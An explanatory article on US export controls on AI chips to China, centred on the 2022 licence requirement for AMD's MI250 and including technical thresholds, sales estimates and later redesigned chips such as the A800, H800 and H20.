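# The US restriction on AMD's MI250 and how far chip export controls slow Chinese AI

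## What AI chips do, how export licensing works, and what it means to slow a country down

The AMD Instinct MI250 is an accelerator, or AI chip, which does the arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In August 2022 the US government told AMD, the American company that designs it, to stop shipping it to China without a licence. Nvidia, which dominates the market for such chips, got the same instruction on the same day for its A100 and H100. That October the government issued a general rule, and it has changed the limits several times since. There is still disagreement about how far these controls have slowed Chinese AI, including about what to measure.

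### Training, inference and the hardware behind them

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which software combines with an input to produce an output. During training, developers feed the model large amounts of text or other data and adjust the parameters slightly at each step to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions with a modest number of powerful cores, while an accelerator has thousands of simpler units that multiply and add at the same time. Each of the "tensor cores" that Nvidia introduced in 2017 could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's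 clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

Arithmetic speed is the figure people quote most. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100, both for 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and halving their length roughly doubles the speed.

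A model's parameters are stored in memory beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which they can move to the arithmetic units. In inference, bandwidth is often a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, one byte each, running on twenty H100s. Producing one fragment of a word requires about 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can do in roughly 0.05 milliseconds. Reading all the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

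Operators get round this by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but each user may then wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cheap answers and fast ones under limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. Leading chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked next to the processor and is the most expensive part of the package.

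Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, matters because no single chip can train a large model in a useful time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, an H100 sustained 700 to 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 22,000 years to complete the run, and a hundred thousand chips would need about 80 days, or longer in practice.

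Communication between chips takes up part of the extra time. Developers give different chips different portions of the data or the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle while they wait for data. Nvidia's own linking technology moves up to 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, compared with 64 for the common standard PCIe 4.0.

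Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer can increase it by using more chips, better chips or more time. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of past growth in training compute came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips. Export controls limit the number and quality of chips. A developer can still run the same chips for longer, but a run that lasts a year may produce a model that rivals have already overtaken.

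### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and applies US controls on exports of commercial technology. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, under which a company may not send a given product to a given destination or user unless BIS approves the sale. This is less strict than a ban, and how much less depends on the standard officials use to review applications. In case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each sale, such as how advanced the technology is, who the customer is and what the exporter will do to prevent misuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it.

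Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, said in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* that under the October 2022 rule, American companies with facilities in China and companies from allied countries would get case-by-case review. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial, with officials looking at the product's non-commercial uses and the risk that it would end up with the military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) estimated in the rule that the new requirements for chips and the computers containing them would bring in 1,600 more applications a year. Because the standard of review is separate from the list of products, a government can reopen trade in a chip while still requiring a licence, as the US later did with Nvidia's H200.

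BIS can impose a licence requirement by publishing a rule, which binds every exporter and describes the product by its technical properties. It can also tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain sales now need a licence because the risk of a dangerous use is too high. Letters are quick, and under the 2022 rule's supercomputer provisions an official may even give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

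The August 2022 restrictions on AMD and Nvidia came as letters of this kind, and the public learned of them from the companies' own statements. The weakness of this method was that manufacturers who build such chips into complete computers had received no letters. When a questioner at Kendler's briefing asked what rules applied to them, BIS declined to comment on individual letters but said that the October rule now governed, and that manufacturers could ship such computers to China without a licence until 21 October. AMD and Nvidia were therefore restricted for about eight weeks before the rule extended the restriction to the firms building their chips into computers.

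Neither AMD nor Nvidia manufactures its own accelerators. They send their designs to TSMC, a company whose factories are mostly in Taiwan and which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A chip can therefore travel from factory to Chinese buyer without touching American soil. The US claims authority over it all the same, through what it calls a foreign direct product rule. For advanced chips the 2022 version works roughly as follows:

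- The chip, or a computer containing it, exceeds the performance limits.
- Specified American technology or software went directly into making it, or the factory (or a major piece of the factory's equipment) is itself the product of such technology.
- The seller knows that it is going to China.

When all of these conditions hold, the foreign seller needs a licence from Washington. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools and design software, so the middle condition excludes very little in practice. Kendler said the rule would also cover Chinese-designed chips, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by designing its own accelerator and having TSMC make it. The October rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, to keep Chinese factories from filling the gap.

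### What the government said it wanted

In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human-rights reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, and carry out calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau considered ordinary controls on military buyers inadequate because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" seeks to remove the barriers between the armed forces and civilian research and business. If an exporter cannot tell a civilian customer from a military one, the remaining option is to control the chip regardless of who buys it.

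Kendler described a broader goal, taken from a speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The US had been content to stay some distance ahead of its competitors in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, but would now try to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kendler said in the same briefing that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible.

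Controls could achieve one of these aims without achieving the other. A weapons laboratory probably needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry, so controls could leave the industry badly short while the laboratory got everything it wanted. Most of the public evidence is about what companies bought, what they trained and how their models score, so it is much more useful for judging the size of the American lead than for judging what Chinese military users have been denied.

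### Counting unlike chips

US rules now use total processing performance (TPP) to determine whether a chip exceeds the control threshold. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing, taking the highest result across the number formats the chip supports. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers the A100 runs about twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result barely changes. The rules multiply by length so that a company cannot make a chip look weaker or stronger by choosing which format to advertise.

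BIS did not use the term TPP until later rules, but the 2022 limit was in substance the same measure. It covered chips that could perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 4,800 in TPP terms, but only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 barely met both conditions. Because both were required, a designer could stay within the rules by slowing a chip's links to other chips without reducing its computing speed, as Nvidia soon did.

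To add up a whole country's chips, analysts mostly use a different unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, defines it as a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

H100e is a convenient unit, but it ignores memory, interconnect and software. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, describes it as a memory-heavy H100 that performs better in inference, but Epoch AI groups the two together when it estimates sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that AMD's programming tools are still less efficient than Nvidia's and have less support from other developers, which makes an AMD chip less useful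 in practice than an Nvidia chip with the same rated speed.

Sometimes even a chip's speed on paper is uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites published figures between 280 and 400 trillion operations per second for variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese chip.

The omissions can affect estimates considerably. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone. A count in H100e is still a reasonable first estimate of a country's computing power, but it is a poorer guide to how many people that country can serve with AI.

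### Four ways to be slower

"Slowing China's AI" can mean at least four things: China has fewer AI chips, its largest training run is smaller, its models trail American ones by a longer time, or its economy uses less AI and pays more for it. These outcomes are loosely connected, so controls could achieve one without achieving another.

All four also require a comparison with what would have happened if the US had never imposed the controls, which nobody can observe. Comparing China before and after the controls is not enough, because everything in this field is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If China's stock had doubled in the same year, its share would have fallen by a third. A critic of the controls could cite the doubling and a supporter could cite the smaller share, but neither figure would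 show what effect the controls had.

The stock of chips is the easiest of the four to connect to export policy, but estimates of it depend on what is included. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, put about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the US.

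Estimating the effect of the controls from such figures requires guessing what Chinese companies would have bought without them. They would probably have bought a lot, since Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman. But chips were scarce everywhere, so some Chinese orders would have gone unfilled or displaced other customers, and Huawei might have sold fewer chips in open competition with Nvidia.

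A country's largest training run depends on how many chips one developer can gather in one place, rather than on how many the country owns. Blablová and Rahman calculate that China's domestic accelerators could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations in a year, twenty times the number used to train Grok 4. They doubt that the chips could produce a leading model, because the supply is split among dozens of developers, much of it goes to inference, and large clusters of Huawei chips have tended to run inefficiently. Export controls did not cause all of that fragmentation. A fair comparison would be with the largest run the best-funded Chinese developer would have paid for if it could have bought chips freely, which depends on its money and ambitions as well as on the supply of chips.

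The capability lag is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on the same tests. Of the four, it comes closest to the "lead" that Kendler spoke of, and it is the hardest to attribute to chips, because developers also differ in money, staff, data and methods, and learn from each other's published work. A lag of some months would very likely have existed without controls. Judging the policy therefore means estimating how much the controls lengthened or shortened the lag. The lag can shrink over time even while the controls keep it longer than it would otherwise be.

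A chip shortage may well affect everyday use of AI before it affects the top-ranked models, though everyday use gets less attention. A company with too few accelerators can reserve its best ones for training and give its customers slower answers, higher prices or tighter limits. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Measuring this kind of slowdown requires estimating how much more AI Chinese businesses and consumers would have used at the prices that plentiful chips would have allowed.

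Timing complicates all these comparisons. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was still used to train frontier models 3.9 years after its release. Chinese companies can keep using chips they bought before a restriction, so a control that eventually has a large effect may appear to do nothing for a year or two.

Researchers have tried to estimate what difference the controls make, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 2022 limits opened a gap of up to 3.54 times between the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the US and the most powerful one Nvidia could export to China. They assume that the controls work and that no company outside the controls' reach sells a comparable chip, and they warn that restrictions give the target country strong incentives to develop substitutes and evade the rules. In December 2025, the Institute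 for Progress estimated that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it exported no advanced chips there, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if it allowed unrestricted sales of the H200. These ranges cover only the supply of chips, and estimating the effect on AI models or their users would require further assumptions.

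## The restriction on AMD's MI250 in August 2022

AMD disclosed the restriction on the MI250 on 31 August 2022. According to Reuters (2022), the company believed that its older MI100 was unaffected and did not expect a material impact on its business. Nvidia disclosed its own restriction the same day and warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

AMD's statement named only the MI250. The newspaper Nikkei soon reported more detail, which Tom's Hardware relayed in *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*. AMD had told its Chinese operations that they now needed a licence to sell the MI250 and the slightly faster MI250X, but could still sell the MI210, a smaller chip of the same generation. These details came from two unnamed sources, though AMD confirmed to Nikkei that it had received a notice. AMD gives 8 November 2021 as the launch date of the MI250X, so Chinese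 customers had had less than ten months to buy one.

### The letters

Nvidia's notice is better documented than AMD's, because Nvidia described it in a filing to the US securities regulator. The trade journal WorldECR quotes the filing at length in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). On 26 August, five days before the public heard, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. The requirement also covered complete systems containing those chips, and any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The government had therefore already chosen the two-part limit it published in October.

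AMD released no comparable text, so public documents don't show whether its letter used the same wording. However, the affected AMD chips are the ones the same limit would cover. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of AMD chips to China and Russia* (2022), an entry in a database of trade measures, records AMD's requirement as starting on 31 August and covering both countries.

Nvidia said that officials wanted to address the risk of military use or diversion to a military user. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the legal basis as a section of the export regulations that covers military users in six countries, including China and Russia, and added that BIS rarely sends "is informed" letters. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson gave the New York Times much the same military and human-rights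 reasons that BIS later gave in the October rule.

The letter to Nvidia also covered technology used to develop or support the chips, and Nvidia warned that it might not finish the H100 on time and might have to move some operations out of China. The government eased these restrictions within a day. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reports that it allowed the exports needed to continue developing the H100, support for American users of the A100 until March 2023, and order handling through Nvidia's Hong Kong facility until September 2023. These exemptions helped Nvidia operate, but Chinese companies still needed Washington's approval to get A100s.

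### Which chips exceeded the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the two-part limit on 7 October 2022, and it took effect for chips on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips.

The exchange figure adds up the speeds of all a chip's connections in both directions, except its links to ordinary working memory. For computing speed, officials use the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a company can't argue that its product is slower in practice. That figure must be for dense grids of numbers, which for Nvidia's A100 is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion, but that relies on skipping zeros in grids that contain many of them.

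The table shows the test applied to each chip at 16 bits, with specifications from AMD's MI200 series data sheet, AMD's MI210 brochure and Nvidia's A100 page.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Multiplied by 16 | Exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Above both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 6,128 | 800 | Yes |
| AMD MI250 | 362.1 | 5,794 | 600 or 800 | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
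| AMD MI100 | 184.6 | 2,954 | 340 | No |
| AMD MI210 | 181 | 2,896 | 364 | No |

AMD's documents give two interconnect figures for the MI250. The table in the data sheet lists up to six links to other chips, at 100 gigabytes per second each, while a footnote in the same document and AMD's product page list eight. The chip meets the rule's threshold either way, because six links already reach 600 gigabytes per second, and the rule uses the manufacturer's highest claim anyway.

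The MI250 exceeded the processing limit by 21% and the MI250X by 28%, while the A100 exceeded it by only 4%. The MI210 fell about 40% short on both conditions. The government seems to have set the limit just below the A100, and AMD's larger chips happened to be well above it.

Unlike Nvidia's A100, AMD's MI250X runs no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so its 8-bit score would be only 3,064, well below the limit. It is much faster than the A100 with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations and AI developers rarely need. The MI250X performs 95.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second on grids of numbers, compared with 19.5 trillion for the A100. Multiplying these speeds by 64 gives the MI250X a score of 6,125, almost exactly its 16-bit score, and the A100 a score of 1,248. The MI250X would therefore have needed a licence even if only its 64-bit performance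 had counted.

The choice of chips fits poorly with the government's stated reasons. Simulations of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles tend to use 64-bit numbers, and the MI210, which remained legal to export, is more than twice as fast at 64 bits as the restricted A100. Tom's Hardware concluded from the specifications that the Commerce Department was more concerned about AI than about scientific supercomputing.

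The October rule partly closed this gap by adding a control on supercomputers. According to the law firm Covington, exporters needed a licence for chips of any speed if they knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 2,200 MI210s would reach the 64-bit figure. From late October 2022, a Chinese company could therefore buy MI210s freely for small systems, but a large cluster might still need a licence.

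### How many AMD chips China was buying

The best available estimate of AMD's sales comes from ChinaTalk's April 2026 article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies have obtained. It estimates that they bought roughly 3,000 MI250Xs and 197,789 A100s before the October 2022 rule. In H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by peak 8-bit speed, the MI250Xs amount to 582 H100e and the A100s to 62,363 H100e. By this measure, AMD supplied 0.9% as much computing power as Nvidia did with the A100.

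Comparing the chips by 8-bit speed lowers AMD's figure. Epoch AI, whose method ChinaTalk uses, chose 8 bits because developers now widely use that format to run models and, at the largest laboratories, to train them. In 2022, 16 bits was more usual for training. At 16 bits, the 3,000 AMD chips are worth about 1,160 H100s and the A100s about 62,400, which raises AMD's figure to 1.9% of Nvidia's. At 64 bits it would be about 7%, roughly eight times the 8-bit figure. AMD matters most for scientific simulation, where the government's military argument is strongest. For AI, its contribution was tiny at both 8 and 16 bits.

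ChinaTalk's figure of 3,000 MI250X sales to China is best read as an informed guess. ChinaTalk says its estimates of legal sales are least certain for the A100 and MI250X, because the manufacturers sold both chips worldwide and the Chinese share is hard to separate. It attributes its numbers to Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI's public database begins in 2022 for Nvidia and only in 2024 for AMD, so the database can't directly support a figure for MI250X sales in 2021 and 2022. Even if the true number were three times as high, the MI250Xs would have supplied only about 3% as much 8-bit computing power as the A100s, or just under 6% as much at 16 bits.

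AMD's revenue is a weak check on the figure of 3,000 chips. AMD (2022) reported revenue of $5,565 million for the third quarter of 2022. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, 3,000 chips would have brought in $30 million over about ten months, or roughly 0.5% of that one quarter's revenue. That fits AMD's statement that it expected no material impact. But AMD could probably have said the same if it had been selling several times as many chips, so the statement only rules out very large sales.

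It is also hard to tell from AMD's later results how much the restriction reduced its sales. Lisa Su, the chief executive, blamed the disappointing third quarter of 2022 on weak demand for personal computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Data Center Sales Set Records, Consumer Products Disappoint*, AMD's data-centre business set another record that quarter because of strong demand for other products, such as its server processors. Revenue from data-centre accelerators did fall sharply, but a summary of the *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. Q3 FY2022 Earnings Call* attributes this to heavy deliveries a year earlier to Frontier, an American government supercomputer. A fall of that size would hide any lost Chinese sales.

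Chinese buyers kept the chips they already had, so China's direct loss was the chips they would have bought after the restriction. If they had bought 3,000 between the launch and the end of August 2022, they were buying about ten a day. At that pace, the letter to AMD prevented the sale of some 500 chips before the general rule replaced it on 21 October. A full year of lost sales would have been about 3,700 chips, with the combined 16-bit speed of 4,500 A100s. These figures assume that demand stayed flat, which conflicts with the argument about substitutes.

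Nvidia's forecast for the quarter included $400 million in potential Chinese sales that might need a licence. The company expected to lose those sales only if customers refused its other products or the government delayed or refused licences. At an assumed $10,000 per chip, $400 million corresponds to up to 40,000 chips in three months. ChinaTalk's estimate implies an average of about 25,000 A100s a quarter over two years, so the two figures are of the same order of magnitude.

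### Why AMD sold so little

On paper, the MI250 was a better chip than Nvidia's A100. It was 16% faster in 16-bit arithmetic, and it had 128 gigabytes of memory, against 80 in the larger version of the A100, with about 60% more memory bandwidth. Chinese technology companies had money and good engineers, and they were buying tens of thousands of A100s a year, but they lacked interest in AMD. This has several likely causes, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

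AMD had designed and marketed the chip mainly for supercomputing. Its product page for the MI250X focuses on high-performance computing and "the era of exascale", meaning machines that perform a billion billion operations per second. The data sheet also advertises AI training, and mentions that AMD's hardware had been selected for the first American exascale supercomputer. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2022 that AMD sold few accelerators and that most of them went into supercomputers in the US and Europe. The Frontier supercomputer was already receiving large deliveries in the third quarter of 2021, before the MI250X officially launched. Chinese internet companies therefore had to wait behind earlier customers for a product that AMD was making in modest numbers.

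The MI250's headline speed was also hard to reach because the MI250 is two processors in one package. As AnandTech noted when AMD announced the series, software sees them as two separate chips. Data moves between them much more slowly than within a single large chip. *Technical information about the MI250x GPU*, an HPC Notes guide for people who program such machines, suggests treating each half of an MI250X as roughly equal to one A100, but warns that each half is likely to be slower than an A100 in machine learning. This is consistent with the specifications, in which half an MI250X has about 61% of an A100's 16-bit speed.

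Software was probably the largest obstacle. Nearly all AI developers wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, either directly or through libraries tuned for Nvidia's chips. AMD had its own platform, ROCm, and its data sheet listed support for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most widely used tools for building AI models, so much ordinary code could in principle run on an MI250. But training a large model also depends on many specialised routines and on engineers who know what to do when a run across hundreds of chips fails. Because Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, engineers there had overwhelmingly gained their experience on its products.

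AMD's later reports suggest that ROCm was still catching up at the time of the ban. AMD told shareholders that version 6 had significantly increased performance in generative AI, supported more frameworks and libraries, and was easier for developers to use. AMD had reason to present its progress favorably to investors, but the improvements it listed are in areas where a Chinese developer would have had trouble in 2022.

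These causes reinforced one another. Because China had few AMD chips, few engineers there learned to use them, and buyers who could get A100s had little reason to be the first to try AMD's chips.

### Would the MI250 have replaced the A100?

So far the restriction on AMD looks almost irrelevant to Chinese AI. The best argument that it mattered is that Chinese companies had ignored AMD because they could buy from Nvidia. If the government had restricted only Nvidia, they would have wanted a legal accelerator as fast as the A100, and the MI250 was already on the market from an established American supplier. Adapting their software would have been expensive, but the alternative would have been slower chips. On this view, the restriction's effect depends on how much AMD would have sold after the A100 disappeared, which is hard to estimate from the 3,000 chips bought while the A100 was freely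 available.

The case for restricting the MI250 along with the A100 is sound, if limited. If the government had restricted only Nvidia's chips, the prospect of winning some of Nvidia's Chinese business would have given AMD a strong reason to send engineers to help customers switch. The government probably could not have restricted the A100 for long without also restricting the MI250.

It is much less clear how much computing power this would have brought to China. Chinese companies would have needed about 170,000 MI250s to match the 16-bit speed of all the A100s that ChinaTalk thinks China had bought. That is 57 times the number of MI250Xs they are thought to have bought. AMD would have had to obtain manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory for a product that would soon be competing with the H100 outside China. AMD could plausibly have supplied tens of thousands over a year or two,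 but that is speculation, and its accounts don't show how much it could have expanded.

Companies that could no longer buy A100s had options besides the MI250. Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia to steer some orders to the slower A30, and said Chinese companies might rent computing power from Amazon or Google. It also named Chinese designs made by TSMC, such as Biren's BR100 and Baidu's Kunlun II, whose specifications could compete with the A100's, though the October rule soon restricted their manufacture. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, also thought the restrictions might push Chinese companies to older chips and slow their progress, according to McGregor. The A30 and rented A100s had the great advantage of running existing Nvidia software. A former executive of AMD's Chinese business told Reuters that customers would continue with the same projects and that the restriction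 "just slows them down".

The MI210 offers a rough test of how much Chinese developers wanted AMD's chips, because it stayed legal until the US tightened its limits in October 2023. It has one processor where the MI250 has two, with exactly half the computing units, memory and memory bandwidth. Two MI210s therefore match one MI250 in almost everything except their links. The links within a pair differ only slightly, since four of AMD's links join the halves of an MI250 and up to three can join two MI210s. Software already treats an MI250 as two chips, so a program written for it should need little change to run on a pair of MI210s. If Chinese developers had badly wanted AMD's technology as a substitute for Nvidia's, they had more than a year to buy it in this form.

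ChinaTalk's list of legally imported chips contains no MI210s. This is only mild evidence against the substitute argument, because the article may have left out a product for which nobody publishes figures. Epoch AI's estimates for AMD start after the MI210 could no longer be legally exported to China.

Even a firm figure of zero for MI210 sales in China would be weak evidence of how much demand there would have been for the MI250 if Nvidia had had nothing comparable to sell. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links, which removed most of the need to switch to AMD. The MI210 was also worse suited to large training runs. AMD's brochure describes directly linked groups of two or four, whereas the MI250 has more links for building larger groups. The supercomputer control also made big installations legally risky. A buyer might have rejected the MI210 for these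 reasons and still have wanted the MI250.

A large model trained on MI210s or MI250s by a Chinese laboratory would be more informative than sales, because it would show that a capable team could get past the software problem without waiting for AMD to fix it. ChinaTalk's article names no such model, but it counts chips and doesn't survey what developers trained on them. Developers also often don't disclose their hardware, particularly where export controls are involved. With only a few thousand suitable AMD chips in the country, laboratories would have had few chances to train such a model even if switching had been easy.

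Later sales show that Chinese interest in AMD could grow, but too slowly to support the argument. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers have bought 32,500 of AMD's MI308X, a chip that could be sold to China under the later limits, compared with about 1.5 million of Nvidia's comparable H20. That is 2% as many chips but almost 10% as much computing power in H100e, well above AMD's 0.9% in 2022. AMD's sales of the MI308 to China were $360 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Finally Makes More Money On GPUs Than CPUs In A Quarter* (2026), which credits years of work on hardware and software for AMD's ability to compete with Nvidia at all. Most of the software work that made these sales possible came after 2022, so the sales are a poor guide to how many MI250s Chinese companies would have bought then.

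The restriction on AMD probably had very little effect of its own on Chinese AI in its first year, and its main value to the US was probably to prevent a gap in the controls from opening later. The size of that gap is unknowable, because it depends on how many chips AMD could have made and how quickly Chinese engineers would have adapted to them. The August letter contributed only a little to closing it, since the October rule would have covered the MI250 seven weeks later anyway. But the letter did prevent a rush of orders in those seven weeks, when Chinese buyers would have known that they could no longer buy the A100 and could have guessed that AMD's chips would be restricted next.

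## Chips redesigned to fit the limits, from the A800 to the MI308

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on the A100 and H100, left nearly all their arithmetic speed intact, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its database of chip sales, the A800 began shipping the same month as the rule, and the H800 before the end of the year.

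### A year of nearly uncut chips

The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, the level at which the rule applied, so even a small cut would have been enough to avoid it. The H100's ran at 900, so Nvidia had to slow them by more than a third. How much performance a customer lost depended on the task. A chip running a model small enough to fit in its own memory hardly uses its links. Training suffers more, but good engineers can recover much of the lost time by sending less data or by sending it while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

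Prices suggest that Chinese buyers didn't consider the H800 much worse than the H100. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that a server with eight H800s sold for about $280,000, and an estimate of $270,000 for a similar server with H100s. But Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so they may have paid full price even if they considered the H800 worse.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the US restricted both in October 2023. In H100-equivalents (H100e), that is roughly 38,000 and 116,000, or 155,000 together. China had obtained about 62,000 H100e from A100s in the two years before the controls. By this count, Chinese companies legally imported about two and a half times as much computing power in the first year of the controls as in the previous two years. Much of the increase came because the H100 generation was three times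 as fast as the A100 generation, and because companies rushed into AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The condition on links had a plausible purpose, since links matter most when training large models, but it allowed unlimited arithmetic speed in any chip with slow enough links. The H800's processing performance was more than three times the 2022 threshold. ChinaTalk attributes this to poorly designed controls, which seems right.

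### The October 2023 limits

The US announced new limits in mid-October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, the rule dropped the test of link speed and added one of performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* sets out the two tiers:

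- **Upper tier:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips in both tiers needed a licence for China, but data-centre chips in the lower tier had a faster route. An exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale and go ahead if officials raised no objection within 25 days.

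Dropping the condition on links was enough to cover the A800 and H800, which score 4,992 and about 15,800, both above the TPP limit, although officials said the density test would cover them. The density test instead addressed companies buying many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and combining them. A small chip that is fast for its size has a high density, so a designer could no longer escape the rule by dividing a large processor into pieces, unless each piece scored below 1,600.

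AMD's older MI210 had been legal under the first rule, but its score of 2,896 is above the later rule's threshold of 2,400. Its density falls in the lower tier if its silicon measures between about 490 and 1,810 square millimetres, a range that includes most large processors. A smaller chip with the same score would be in the upper tier. AMD therefore needed a licence or a successful notification to keep selling the MI210 in China. Tom's Hardware's *AMD lists mystery MI388X AI GPU in official docs* quotes AMD's list of products it could no longer ship there without a licence, which names the MI250 and three chips of the newer MI300 generation. The list omits the MI210, perhaps because the notification route was open or because hardly anyone was still buying it.

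Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the changes would "significantly slow" China's development of the next generation of frontier AI, and promised to update the rules at least once a year. Industry groups objected. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that American firms would lose the most profitable part of their market, leaving them less money for research into their next chips, and that China would have more reason to develop its own.

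### Why the H20 was legal and who wanted it

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, began shipping in February 2024, about four months after the new limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. It also had to stay below a density of 3.2, which at that TPP requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. The processor in Nvidia's H100 generation measures 814 square millimetres, and a TPP of 2,368 on that area gives a density of 2.9. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

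To fit the limits, Nvidia made the H20 about 85% slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but the rule did not limit memory. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high memory bandwidth, and judges it arguably better than an H100 at running a trained model.

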